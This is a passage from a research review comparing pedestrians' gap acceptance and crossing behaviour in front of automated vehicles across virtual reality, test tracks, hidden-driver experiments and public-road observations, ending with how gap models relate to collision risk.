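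The percentages therefore measure how often people started too late for their usual pace, not how often a car would have hit them. They are also based on only a few cases: 11 steps on the track, 31 in the projection room and 6 in the headset. The difference between the track and the headset could easily be due to chance.

Asking people to step forward instead of crossing may also change which gaps they accept. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) describes an experiment with virtual automated cars in which participants either crossed the street or took steps at its edge to show their decision. When they did not have to cross, their critical gap was significantly lower and they felt less stress.

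All three groups in Schneider and colleagues' experiment may therefore have accepted shorter gaps than they would have walked through. The comparison between the groups is still fair if the effect is the same in each. The finding may also help explain why people who had to walk between virtual shuttles in Delft were more cautious than Woodman and colleagues' participants.

### Comparisons with traffic on a street

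A test track is still artificial, because participants have no errand and know that researchers are watching. Angulo and colleagues (2023) filmed 153 pedestrians on a real street in Virginia, at a marked crossing without signals and in human-driven traffic, and had 49 people cross a virtual copy in a headset. According to Ye and colleagues, the critical gap was 5.12 s on the street and 7 s in the headset. People in the headset also waited longer, but walked at about the same speed.

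The 1.9 s difference is three times the difference between track and headset in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. Part of the 1.9 s may come from the traffic. Guo, Angulo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking infrastructure design*, describe what appears to be the same virtual street. They generated the gaps between virtual cars to match those that pedestrians had accepted on the real street.

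Such traffic contains few of the short gaps that real pedestrians reject. Someone who lets a 5 s gap pass will probably see a longer one soon, whereas on a real street they may wait a long time for the next good gap. People wearing the headset would then have had a reason to hold out for longer gaps even if they saw and judged the traffic exactly as they would outdoors.

The virtual cars in Guo and colleagues' experiment also stopped if a collision seemed likely. At the ordinary painted crosswalk, 30 of the 49 participants with analysable crossings stopped partway across, usually to see what the car would do. If Angulo and colleagues used the same cars, their critical gap of 7 s reflects some negotiation with yielding cars as well as judgements of gaps.

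An older comparison shows that a simulator can appear valid without giving the right values. *Design and Validation Techniques for Highly Immersive Simulator Systems* (Feldstein, 2024) describes the study, in which Schwebel and colleagues (2008) tested 74 adults and 102 children. In the simulator, participants stood on an artificial kerb in front of three monitors and stepped down onto a pressure plate when they would cross. The view then changed to show a figure walking across at a constant speed matching their own. Beside a real road with human-driven traffic, the children shouted when they would cross or took two steps towards the road. Adults also crossed the road.

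Schwebel and colleagues found significant correlations between behaviour in the two settings and concluded that the simulator was valid. Feldstein objects that a correlation shows only that people who leave larger margins on the road tend to leave larger ones in the simulator too. If everyone's margin were exactly 2 s shorter in the simulator, the correlation would be perfect, but many of the virtual crossings might end in a collision.

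Feldstein re-examined the original data for 72 of the adults. The virtual street had 12.0 cars a minute and the real one had 13.9, a significant difference, so people did not face the same choice of gaps. Crossing times also differed significantly. People on the real road could speed up or slow down as a car approached, but the figure on the screen could not. Therefore, even if the margins had been identical, people might have judged the approaching cars differently.

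### The last safe moment

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, found that people took more risk in virtual reality. Thirty participants faced a single approaching vehicle, once outdoors and once in a headset, and stepped back when they felt it was no longer safe to cross. Schneider and colleagues report that the vehicle was on average 2.8 s away at that moment in reality, but only about 2 s away in the headset.

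The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality take longer to commit to either decision. Hesitating makes people appear cautious when the task is to step forward, because they start late, but reckless when the task is to step back, because they let the car come closer. A delay of 0.4 to 0.5 s, as in Schneider and colleagues' simulators, would account for about half of the 0.8 s difference in the step-back task.

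Outside virtual reality, Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back when the car was about the same number of seconds away, whatever its speed. In the headset, they seemed to step back when it was a fixed distance away, whatever its speed. A fixed distance of 20 m, for example, would leave 2.4 s at 30 km/h but 1.4 s at 50 km/h. Hesitation would not explain this effect of speed, because a delay would shorten the time left by the same number of seconds at both speeds.

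This difference is a failure of relative validity. A researcher using that headset would conclude that people accept less time in front of faster cars, although the same people did not do so outdoors. Schneider and colleagues' results point in the same direction, with the uncertainty already described. The displays may therefore have caused part of the speed effect in earlier screen and projection-room experiments. Moore's roadside observations from 1953 cannot settle this because they compare speeds at equal distance, not equal time.

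Schneider and colleagues also describe a comparison by Bhagavathula and colleagues (2018), which likewise showed participants one vehicle at a time, on a test track and in a headset. In the headset, people were less willing to cross and thought the vehicle was going faster, but they judged its distance much as they did on the track. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, which appears to report on the same work, describes tasks in which people stated whether they intended to cross and rated the risk. These answers don't measure the last moment at which people think it is safe to cross, which is another reason not to expect the two headset studies to agree.

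### An automated car and its virtual copy

*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared real and virtual crossings in front of an automated vehicle. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 used a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and a virtual copy of it in a headset. The real car drove itself, with a backup driver and a supervisor on board.

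Participants waited with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 m away, travelling at 30 km/h. At that speed it would have reached them in 4.8 s, but in all four scored trials it stopped for them. In two trials it braked gently, at 0.9 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes about 39 m, so the car was slowing almost from the moment the participant turned round. In the other two it braked harder, at 1.8 m/s², which takes about 19 m, so it first kept its full speed for roughly 2.5 s.

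The car drove on only in a warm-up trial, which participants just watched, so the experiment measured how soon people recognise and trust that a car is yielding. It cannot provide a critical gap. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) describes field tests in which the same group deliberately did not tell participants that the car would always stop. Participants could still have begun to expect it after a trial or two.

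In one trial with each kind of braking, a light strip on the bumper turned from red to green about a third of the way through the braking. With the lights off, people in the headset let the car come significantly closer before they decided to cross than they did at the real crosswalk. They also felt less safe. With the lights on, the difference between the two settings was smaller and not significant. In all four trials, people in the headset watched the car for longer, especially while crossing, and walked slightly more slowly.

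Martín Serrano and colleagues combined four measures to estimate how certain it was that people were more cautious in the headset:

| Braking | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99.9% | 72.5% |
| Harder | 99.7% | 26.4% |

These figures overstate the certainty because the method used to combine the measures assumes they are independent. Two of them partly overlap, since a person who watches the car for longer before deciding will decide when it is closer. When the lights were off, the distance to the car is strong enough evidence by itself, at 99.8 and 99.3 per cent.

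In the headset, the light strip led people to decide earlier with both kinds of braking, but at the real crosswalk it did so only when the car braked gently. People at the crosswalk decided earlier in front of a gently braking car without the lights than in front of a harder braking car with them.

If headset users generally pay more attention to lights and less to braking, headset experiments will exaggerate how much external displays help. This would affect much of the research, since so many headset experiments test displays. However, the virtual lights may simply have been easier to see than the real ones in bright sunshine. Martín Serrano and colleagues recommend that future work match the brightness of the two.

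The virtual car's movement was also harder to judge. The computer drew only 15 to 20 images a second, so a car at 30 km/h jumped forward by about half a metre between images. Half of the participants had never worn a headset, and another third had worn one once. Slow graphics and an unfamiliar device may have caused some of their caution, and better equipment and more practice could reduce both problems.

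### Possible causes

Real and virtual crossings differ in many ways at once, so a comparison between them cannot show which difference matters. Some researchers have varied one feature by itself:

| Feature | Where researchers varied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing or only stepping | Headset, automated cars | Lower critical gap without crossing |
| Visible virtual body | Headset | Shorter gaps accepted with a body |
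| Natural walking | Headset, distance judgements only | Better distance perception than when standing |
| Eye height | Headset, pilot runs with pods | More gaps accepted when the view was too high |
| Field of view | Real driving, time estimates only | Narrow view changed inexperienced drivers' estimates |

The results for the virtual body and natural walking come from Maruhn, and Woodman and colleagues did the pilot runs. In the driving experiment, which Feldstein cites, Cavallo and Laurent (1988) restricted people's view to 10 degrees. This is far narrower than the view in a modern headset, so the result shows only that side vision can matter.

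Schneider and colleagues found that gap acceptance in the projection room was closer to that on the track than gap acceptance in the headset was, even though the projection room had no stereoscopic depth. The headset showed both stereoscopic depth and a virtual body, so a lack of either cannot explain why people wearing it were cautious. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may hold back from quick movements when they cannot see the real room around them.

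People in virtual reality often underestimate distances, an error known as distance compression. This doesn't necessarily make a car seem to arrive sooner, because if everything looks 20 per cent closer, the car also seems to cover less ground each second. A car 50 m away at 50 km/h then looks like a car 40 m away at 40 km/h, and both arrive in 3.6 s. The road looks narrower too, which should make people bolder. Compression would make people more cautious mainly if they judged by distance and ignored speed, as Feldstein and Dyszak's participants seemed to do in the headset.

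Compression should not affect looming either, because a correctly adjusted display shows the car at the right visual angle, however far away the viewer thinks it is. But the display's resolution may be too low to show how that angle grows. If a headset spreads 1440 pixels over 110 degrees, a car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 100 m is only 13 or 14 pixels across. At 50 km/h, it grows by about two pixels in the next second.

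People would then have little evidence of the car's speed until it came closer. This fits Schneider and colleagues' suggestion that limited resolution shortens the time available for a decision. If people can judge a car only within 100 m, they have 12 s at 30 km/h but 7.2 s at 50 km/h. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half their field of vision, recommends sharper displays, longer approaches and sound to help participants perceive a virtual car's speed. None of the comparisons above varied resolution alone.

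Sound could matter most for people who are not yet looking at the car. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2015) in which people detected the sounds of electric vehicles later in virtual reality than on a real street. In most gap experiments, participants already know that a car is coming, so poor sound probably affects their choices less than it would a distracted pedestrian's. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) lists display lag and headset weight as other possible causes of differences between virtual and real crossing.

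Only Feldstein and Dyszak's results fit the prediction that people take more risks in virtual reality because a virtual car cannot hurt them. In the other headset comparisons, people were more cautious in virtual reality, so the lack of danger cannot have been the main influence, though it may have partly offset an even stronger tendency towards caution. Most participants in Schneider and colleagues' simulators rated a possible collision as at least "dangerous", perhaps because they answered as if the cars were real.

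Augmented reality lets researchers study danger more directly, because people stand at a real road and see harmless virtual cars on it. Maruhn judged one such system suitable for pedestrian research, though it too lacked absolute validity.

High realism ratings do not show that people behave the same way in virtual reality as on a real street. Guo and colleagues' participants gave the virtual street 4.3 out of 5 for consistency with real crossings. Martín Serrano and colleagues' participants gave a similar score for the feeling of being at a crosswalk, but they behaved differently at the virtual crosswalk than at the real one.

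### Can one correction factor work?

If virtual reality always lengthened the accepted gap by the same proportion, researchers could multiply their results by a constant. The three experiments with comparable times give very different constants:

| Comparison | Real value | Virtual value | Multiply virtual value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, projection room | 3.08 s | 3.21 s | 0.96 |
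| Schneider and colleagues, headset | 3.08 s | 3.68 s | 0.84 |
| Angulo and colleagues, headset | 5.12 s | 7 s | 0.73 |
| Feldstein and Dyszak, headset | 2.8 s | 2 s | 1.4 |

In Woodman and colleagues' road scenes, the gap that half of pedestrians would accept was about 4.1 s. Applying the three headset factors to that figure gives a range of 3.0 to 5.7 s. Most pedestrians would cross in a 4 s spacing if the value were 3.0 s, but most would wait if it were 5.7 s.

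Some of this disagreement arises because the tasks measure different things: the last moment to step back is not a critical gap. But a single correction factor fails even within one simulator. In Schneider and colleagues' projection room, the gap accepted 50 per cent of the time was almost the same as on the track at 50 km/h, but about a quarter of a second longer than on the track at 30 km/h. A single factor would also shift all the results in the same direction, but people in the room accepted 2 s gaps more often than on the track and 4 s gaps less often. Shortening every gap to correct the error at 4 s would increase the error at 2 s, and the shortest gaps matter most for estimates of collision risk.

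*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) cites a comparison in which video, virtual reality and hidden-driver vehicles gave only slightly different results. It also cites evidence that people estimate arrival times consistently in video and in real life. These findings are encouraging for the set-ups that produced them, but the choice of equipment, traffic and task clearly affects results too much to assume that the findings apply to other simulators.

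Calibrating each simulator separately is more workable. Researchers could repeat a few of their simulator's combinations of speed and gap on a test track, with the same instructions and kind of participant, then fit one correction for the position of the acceptance curve and another for its steepness. Schneider and colleagues' data could be used to calibrate their own two simulators, but only for young adults and single cars at 30 to 50 km/h. Platoons of lorries, or of pods moving at walking pace, would each need their own measurements with real vehicles.

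## Real vehicles: hidden-driver studies and observation on public roads

Researchers need measurements taken beside real vehicles to calibrate a simulator. Few studies have taken them with vehicles that drive themselves or appear to, and even fewer have measured gaps. Most recorded how safe people felt, how much they trusted the vehicle, or whether they walked in front of or behind it.

### Cars that only look driverless

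*Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) came closest to a gap-acceptance experiment. Participants stood beside a closed road in Delft as a car approached. The person in the driver's seat only pretended to drive, while the passenger controlled the car with a joystick. In some trials the fake driver read a newspaper, and in others the car carried signs on its roof or on its bonnet and sides. Each participant also encountered an ordinary car.

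Most participants said afterwards that the car had driven itself at least some of the time, so the disguise worked. Most also noticed the differences in appearance and said these had influenced them, but their critical gaps and reported stress did not differ significantly between the versions of the car. The critical gap seems to be the time left before the car arrived when a participant decided not to cross in front of it. This measure is closer to the last safe moment that Feldstein and Dyszak measured than to a choice among gaps of fixed length, because each participant judged a single car.

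A null result from an experiment of this kind rules out only large effects. Suppose 25 people judge both cars, and the difference between a person's two critical gaps has a standard deviation of 1 s. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.6 s, but only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 s.

Signs and newspapers can affect a gap judgement only if people see them in time. A car at 30 km/h is 33 m away when it is 4 s from the crossing line, which is a long distance from which to read a sign or see what someone behind a windscreen is doing. In a pilot study, Rodríguez Palmeiro asked participants whether they had seen the signs before deciding not to cross.

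Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, disguised a human-driven car as an automated one, fitted a strip of lights along the top of its windscreen, and asked people how safe they felt. The middle of the strip lit up when the car was supposedly driving itself. The light spread to the sides when the car was about to yield and shrank back when it was about to set off. The strip did not signal to pedestrians when to cross.

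The first experiment mainly tested whether nine people at a zebra crossing could understand the lights. In the second, 24 people in a car park encountered the disguised car with and without the lights, and a conventional car. They felt significantly less safe in front of the disguised car without the lights than in front of the same car with the lights or the conventional car.

The missing driver may not be the whole reason. Participants had taken a short training course on what the lights meant, so those who then met the car without lights may have been reacting to the missing lights as much as to the missing driver.

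Habibovic and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016), who examined 67 encounters between pedestrians and a car with a hidden driver. People generally behaved as they do around any car, unless the car did something reckless, such as braking late. This is compatible with the unease in the car park, since someone can feel uncomfortable and still cross at the usual moment. But 67 encounters are too few to reveal an uncommon reaction. If one pedestrian in twenty refused to walk in front of a car with no visible driver, there would be only about three refusals in the sample.

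### What a hidden driver cannot reproduce

A major advantage of disguising the driver is that researchers can change who seems to be driving without changing the rest of the car, which the virtual comparison of a Volvo with a small shuttle in Delft could not do. These studies also use a real car, which can injure people.

However, the hidden driver can see the pedestrian and may respond without meaning to. If someone leans forward at the kerb when the car is 33 m away, and the driver slows from 30 to 27 km/h, the time to arrival grows from 4.0 to 4.4 s, a change as large as many of the effects researchers are trying to detect. A joystick may also control the car less smoothly than pedals would, making the disguised car move differently from the ordinary one. Researchers can check for both problems by measuring the car's speed, which Rodríguez Palmeiro obtained from the video recordings.

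A fake driver with a newspaper is also ambiguous, because a pedestrian may conclude either that the car is driving itself or that its driver is dangerously distracted. In earlier work by Habibovic and colleagues, people found it stressful when the person at the wheel was reading or talking on the phone. If the automation reassures some participants and the inattention alarms others, the average gap may not change. A driver's seat that looks empty avoids this confusion but is harder to stage.

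The main limitation is that the hidden driver does not drive like a robotaxi, as Deng and He pointed out about studies with passengers. The method can show how people first react to a car that seems to have no driver, but not what they would learn from months of watching real automated cars brake, hesitate or drive on.

### Shuttles in a London shared space

Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, studied people around shuttles that did drive themselves. In 2018, four electric pods carried passengers along a 3.4 km route in Greenwich, London. The pods travelled at 15 km/h through a space that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. Each was labelled "driverless" and carried a steward who could take over in an emergency. Reflective windows hid the occupants' faces from people outside.

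Over five weeks, observers noted what 330 people did when they met a pod. Only 66 of them were crossing its path, at a T-junction without markings. The other 264 were walking, jogging or cycling along the same route when they and the pod passed each other. The observers recorded a crossing only if the pod was already approaching at a constant speed when the person arrived.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Hulse reports:

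| What people did | People | Entered with the pod 10 m away or less | Not paying attention | Sped up while crossing | Slowed down while crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 32 | 17 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Crossed behind it | 27 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Waited until it had passed | 7 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Hulse classes a gap of 10 m or less as unsafe. A vehicle travelling at 15 km/h covers 10 m in 2.4 s. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.4 m, about the width of one lane. By Hulse's threshold, 74 per cent of the people who did not wait accepted an unsafe gap.

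That figure overstates how many people took a risk. Those who crossed behind the pod entered the crossing while it was approaching and then walked round its back. They timed their steps to the pod's rear, much as people on the Munich test track set off before the first car had passed. Only 17 of the 66 people, about a quarter, accepted a short gap by crossing in front of the pod at short range.

Even so, these pedestrians were bold. Only 11 per cent waited, compared with 35 to 40 per cent in the studies of human-driven traffic that Hulse cites. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a sample of 66 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 20 per cent. In a closer comparison, Kaparias and colleagues (2016) observed human-driven traffic on another London street after its conversion to a shared space. Pedestrians there accepted shorter gaps than before, but none shorter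 than 3 s.

Several things besides automation could explain the difference. The pods were slow, few and small, and people were used to having the space to themselves. The observers also judged distances by eye. When a group crossed, they recorded only one member, preferably someone who differed from the last person observed.

Hulse concludes that people did not take more risks around the pods, contrary to Millard-Ball's prediction. The crossings do not support this conclusion very well because there was no comparison with the same pods under visible human control. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction. The trial could have included this comparison if the steward had openly driven the pods on alternate days.

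The other evidence for the conclusion is stronger on caution but less informative about gaps. In a survey before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich rated pedestrians as equally at risk around automated and human-driven vehicles. On the shared path, 95 per cent of people moved aside for a pod approaching head-on, and 73 per cent for one approaching from behind. Many of those who did not move for a pod behind them may not have heard its quiet electric motor.

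One man exploited the pod's caution by deliberately staying in front of it and making it follow him slowly. He finally gestured at it aggressively and let it through. Another person made a pod stop by pressing his face almost against its window. These were two of 264 cases, from the first weeks that anyone there had shared the path with a motor vehicle.

Madigan and colleagues (2019), whose work Hulse summarises, analysed video of automated shuttles run by the European project CityMobil2 in France and Greece. They found no evidence that pedestrians and cyclists would stop or change path to give way. The analysis combined people who crossed in front of the shuttles with people who passed alongside them, and some of the crossing points were marked, so it is hard to tell whether people insisted on their priority, exploited the shuttle or simply had enough room. In a small German shuttle study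 by Löcken and colleagues (2019), observers saw few crossings, but in three of them an inattentive pedestrian walked out less than 10 m in front of the vehicle.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, ran their study on a public road where robotaxis carry paying passengers. Thirty-three people, nearly all under 35, walked back and forth over a zebra crossing about 15 m long for 20 minutes. The crossing had no traffic light, and the traffic included buses, lorries and ordinary cars. Pony.ai sent one of its robotaxis past repeatedly to make encounters more frequent. A light on the roof showed when a robotaxi was driving itself.

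Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after, and Chang and colleagues report that trust in automated vehicles rose significantly. The cars had always slowed or stopped for the participants. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may come from answering the same questions twice or from getting used to a busy road.

Trust rose most among people who said they felt safe crossing in front of automated vehicles. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experience reinforces existing attitudes. But participants answered the safety questions after the crossings, along with the second trust questionnaire. Someone impressed by the crossings would have scored highly on both, whatever they thought beforehand.

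The experimenters told participants that the Pony.ai car was fully unmanned, but a safety driver sat in its front seat and never intervened. Pedestrians who noticed the driver may have trusted that person as well as the car.

It is unclear how much a rise in trust would change the gaps people accept. In the lorry experiment by Ye and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with an accepted gap only about a tenth of a second shorter. People who have just watched a dozen cars stop for them may respond more strongly, because they have learned something about the cars and not just reported an attitude.

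A drone 50 m above the crossing filmed the paths of the participants and all the traffic around them. If each person crossed once every 40 s, the film contains about 1,000 crossings. Researchers could use it to extract every gap that participants accepted or rejected in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars, and test whether the accepted gaps became shorter over the 20 minutes. Chang and colleagues do not report any gap data. HKUST(GZ), the university in Guangzhou where the study took place, has also been collecting drone recordings of traffic with Pony.ai robotaxis since December 2024, but its project description covers traffic flow and includes no results on crossing.

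Such an analysis would have to account for the task, because asking people to cross as many times as possible gave participants a reason to accept gaps they would normally refuse.

### Who was driving the recording car?

Automated vehicles record their surroundings, so their sensors are a possible source of data on pedestrians. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. They selected 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording car and tried to predict, second by second, whether each would speed up or slow down.

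Those pedestrians were crossing in front of human drivers. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), written by people who helped to build the dataset, states that expert drivers drove the cars by hand. It is easy to think otherwise, because the paper's abstract says that a fully autonomous vehicle collected the data. The cars, two Renault Zoes covered in sensors, came from a robotaxi company's fleet and were capable of automated driving, but did not use it while recording. The results by Al-Haideri and Farooq therefore belong with those on human-driven traffic, although some of the pedestrians may have thought the cars were automated.

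The model is also poor at predicting whether pedestrians slow down or speed up. It was right 58 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 52 per cent of the time. This is partly because of how Al-Haideri and Farooq defined the two categories. They divided the distance a pedestrian covered in each second by the distance expected at their current speed, and counted a ratio below 0.99 as slowing down and a higher one as speeding up. Someone walking steadily has a ratio close to 1, so tiny measurement errors decide which label they get.

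In the fitted model, pedestrians were more likely to speed up when the car's image grew quickly, as if to get out of its way. The reported t-values (each coefficient divided by its standard error) reach 235. The standard errors are probably far too small, because the model's predictions are only slightly better than guessing.

A more basic limitation is that the sample includes only people who completed a crossing. It leaves out those who looked at the car and waited, so the data cannot show which gaps pedestrians reject. The recordings are not typical traffic either. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) explain in *nuScenes* that they hand-picked 1,000 interesting scenes of 20 s each, including jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations. The drives they chose from averaged only 16 km/h.

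*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that most other public collections, including Waymo's, mix manual and automated driving. *PAVE* (2025), which describes another such collection, reports that Waymo's released labels do not identify which mode the car was in.

A newer set of recordings, *InterScenes* (2026), avoids this. Researchers drove a production car around Shanghai during rush hour with its assisted-driving function on, and recorded encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. One camera filmed the driver and the dashboard. To people at the kerb, the car must have looked much like any other with a driver in it. Comparing it with manually driven cars could therefore show how people respond to the way software drives when they do not know that software is driving. Hidden-driver studies instead test how people respond when they believe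 a car is driving itself but a person is driving it.

### A matched comparison, but for drivers

The uncertainty about Waymo's recordings affects the study by Alhuraish and colleagues, who found that drivers changing lanes moved in closer ahead of Waymo cars than ahead of human-driven ones. A person may have been driving in an unknown share of the 706 Waymo cases. Those cases would dilute the difference if drivers respond to how the Waymo behaves, but not if they respond to the sensors on its roof.

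The design used by Alhuraish and colleagues is still worth copying. They compared lane changes in front of a Waymo with those in front of other vehicles up to 75 m away in the same recordings, so weather, road and traffic were similar. They then repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was 7.5 m for the 291 lane changes in front of a Waymo and 9.3 m for the 1,007 in front of other vehicles. This difference was almost as large as in the full sample, so speed does not explain it.

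Two of the distances that Alhuraish and colleagues report are inconsistent. The median gap in front of a Waymo was 7.6 m when the other car entered the lane, but the median of the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre was 12.1 m. The smallest distance in a manoeuvre cannot be larger than the distance at any moment within it. The figures for human-driven vehicles have the same problem, so Alhuraish and colleagues must have measured at least one of the two quantities differently from how they define it.

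No one seems to have published a similar comparison for pedestrians. It would need a list of every gap that people at a particular kerb accepted or refused in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars. The analyst would pair each gap in front of a robotaxi with an equally long gap in front of a human-driven car travelling at the same speed in the same lane, and compare how often people crossed.

Waymo's public recordings are a poor source for this because each lasts only 9.1 s. A pedestrian who refuses a 3 s gap and then a 4 s gap may still be at the kerb when the recording ends. The human-driven cars in the recordings also always have a Waymo vehicle nearby, which the pedestrian may be watching instead. A drone or a camera fixed above a crossing would record each pedestrian's whole wait and include moments with no Waymo vehicle in sight.

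### Why street gaps mislead

Researchers observing pedestrians on public roads do not control the gaps in traffic. Suppose that the gaps in front of human-driven cars are 2, 3, 4 and 5 s, and that robotaxis follow at a greater distance, leaving gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, with each gap equally common within its set. A pedestrian who accepts any gap of 4 s or more will accept half of the gaps in front of human-driven cars, with a mean of 4.5 s, and three quarters of those in front of robotaxis, with a mean of 5 s. The pedestrian's critical gap is the same in both cases, but an analyst would conclude from the acceptance rates that robotaxis make people bolder, and from the mean accepted gaps that they make people more cautious.

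Matching gaps by length solves this problem, but it does not account for braking, which a robotaxi may begin as soon as it detects someone walking towards the kerb. A person who steps out while the car is braking may count as accepting the original gap, a longer one or a visibly yielding car, depending on when and how the analyst measures. Hulse reduced this difficulty by counting only pods that approached at a constant speed, though a pod could still brake once someone had stepped out.

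Analysts also rarely know what a pedestrian believed about the vehicle. The London pods carried a label and the Guangzhou cars had a roof light, but pedestrians may miss these if they are looking at their phones, at other traffic or into the sun. Many participants in the Delft headset experiment did not recognise the shuttle as automated, although it was the only thing approaching, and the share who fail to notice could well be higher on a busy street. Asking pedestrians after they cross would help, if researchers could stop enough of them.

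Robotaxi companies could resolve much of this with their logs, which contain the paths of huge numbers of pedestrians along with the car's speed, its braking and whether a person was driving. But they release only short, selected excerpts, and Waymo's omit whether a person was driving. Outsiders can film a crossing, but they cannot tell whether a car slowed because it had detected the pedestrian or for some other reason.

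### What people learn from living with them

Most of these studies observed people with little experience of automated vehicles. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities who regularly encountered driverless cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. The most common responses were to be more cautious around the cars, to let them pass, and to wave or stare at them. Some took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. Some tried to make eye contact even when there was nobody inside.

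Interviews can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often it happens, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Nordhoff and colleagues found seven of the participants on an internet forum about self-driving cars and two more through those seven. Enthusiasts may pay more attention to such cars than other residents do. The waving and staring suggest that the cars were still a novelty, even to people who saw them regularly.

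Their caution seems to conflict with the rising trust in Guangzhou and with the trial of automated minibuses that Camara and colleagues cite, in which people began to step out on purpose after some days of watching the vehicles stop. But the cars in Guangzhou and the minibuses reliably stopped, whereas Ionescu described robotaxis in San Francisco that repeatedly drove past a man at a marked crosswalk. If people learn from what the vehicles do, experience should make them bolder where vehicles reliably stop and more careful where they don't.

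It is hard to measure the effect of experience by comparing one year with the next, because the software also changes. Waymo, for example, had made its cars more assertive by late 2025. A pedestrian who waits for longer gaps than a year earlier may have lost confidence in the cars or correctly noticed that they now yield less. Researchers could isolate the effect of experience by comparing residents with newcomers at the same crossing in the same week, when both groups face the same software.

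### Agreement and conflict with virtual reality

The results from real and virtual roads agree best on the effect of a vehicle's appearance. In Delft, neither the disguised car nor the shuttle shown in a headset significantly changed people's choices, though neither experiment could rule out a modest effect. Driving style mattered in both settings. Rothenbücher and colleagues found that pedestrians departed from their usual behaviour when the car braked late, and Jayaraman and colleagues found that participants trusted virtual cars less when the cars drove aggressively.

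An external display may make up for the absent driver, which would explain why the findings on comfort seem to conflict. People in the car park felt less safe when the car seemed to have no driver, but only when the lights were missing. In two headset experiments reviewed by Tran and colleagues, which tested external displays, it made little difference to participants' ratings whether an attentive operator or nobody sat inside.

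The gap lengths are harder to reconcile. In London, 17 of 66 people crossed in front of a real pod that was at most 2.4 s away. None of Woodman and colleagues' participants accepted a 2 s gap between virtual pods at a similar speed, and Li and colleagues' participants walked into only 3 per cent of the 3 s gaps between virtual shuttles. Most headset comparisons likewise found that people were more cautious in virtual reality than outdoors.

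Part of the difference comes from the situation, because the London pedestrians met one pod at a time and often had no vehicle to let past first. Li and colleagues' participants were no less bold in front of the first shuttle. When the shuttles kept their speed, they crossed ahead of it in about two thirds of trials, compared with just under half of the Londoners. An operator therefore cannot use either set of figures to correct the other, and nobody has yet observed pedestrians encountering a real platoon.

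In an experiment by Dommes and colleagues (2021), which Ye and colleagues summarise, sixty people crossed a road with two-way traffic in virtual reality. They started later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars, much like the cautious residents in the American interviews. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps in front of human-driven cars in the far lane. A robotaxi that gives way may therefore lead people to step in front of a human-driven car that does not stop. The street studies have not examined this danger. The Guangzhou crossing had two-way traffic with both kinds of vehicle, so researchers could use the drone recordings to check whether this happens on a real road.

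## What gap-acceptance models can say about collisions

Most pedestrians who accept a short gap reach the other side unharmed. A collision happens only if the pedestrian is also too slow to get clear and the vehicle fails to stop. A gap-acceptance model predicts only the decision to cross, so it cannot give a collision rate without estimates of how often the other two conditions occur.

### From an accepted gap to a collision

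| Step towards an injury | What it depends on | Does a gap model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian meets a short gap | Traffic, spacing, number of people crossing | No |
| They accept it | Gap length, speed, waiting time, expectations | Yes |
| They are still in the vehicle's path when it is due | Starting time, walking speed | Only some models |
| The vehicle detects them too late | Sensors, light, parked vehicles | No |
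| It cannot stop in the distance left | Speed, reaction time, braking | No |
| The impact injures them | Impact speed, age, shape of the vehicle | No |

In an invented example that combines these steps, 100,000 pedestrians a year meet a 3 s gap at a crossing, and 4 per cent, or 4,000 people, accept it. If they start 0.5 s after the gap opens, they have 2.5 s to walk the 2.65 m needed to clear a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. Anyone walking slower than 1.06 m/s is still in the car's path when it arrives. If one in ten is that slow, 400 people a year depend on the car to brake. If it brakes too late for one in 200 of them, it hits two people a year.

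An error at any step carries through to the result, so a model that overestimates the acceptance rate by a factor of two also doubles the predicted collisions. Multiplying the averages for each step can also give a wrong result, because the steps affect one another. For example, people who accept short gaps may walk faster than others, and drivers usually slow down when they see someone step out.

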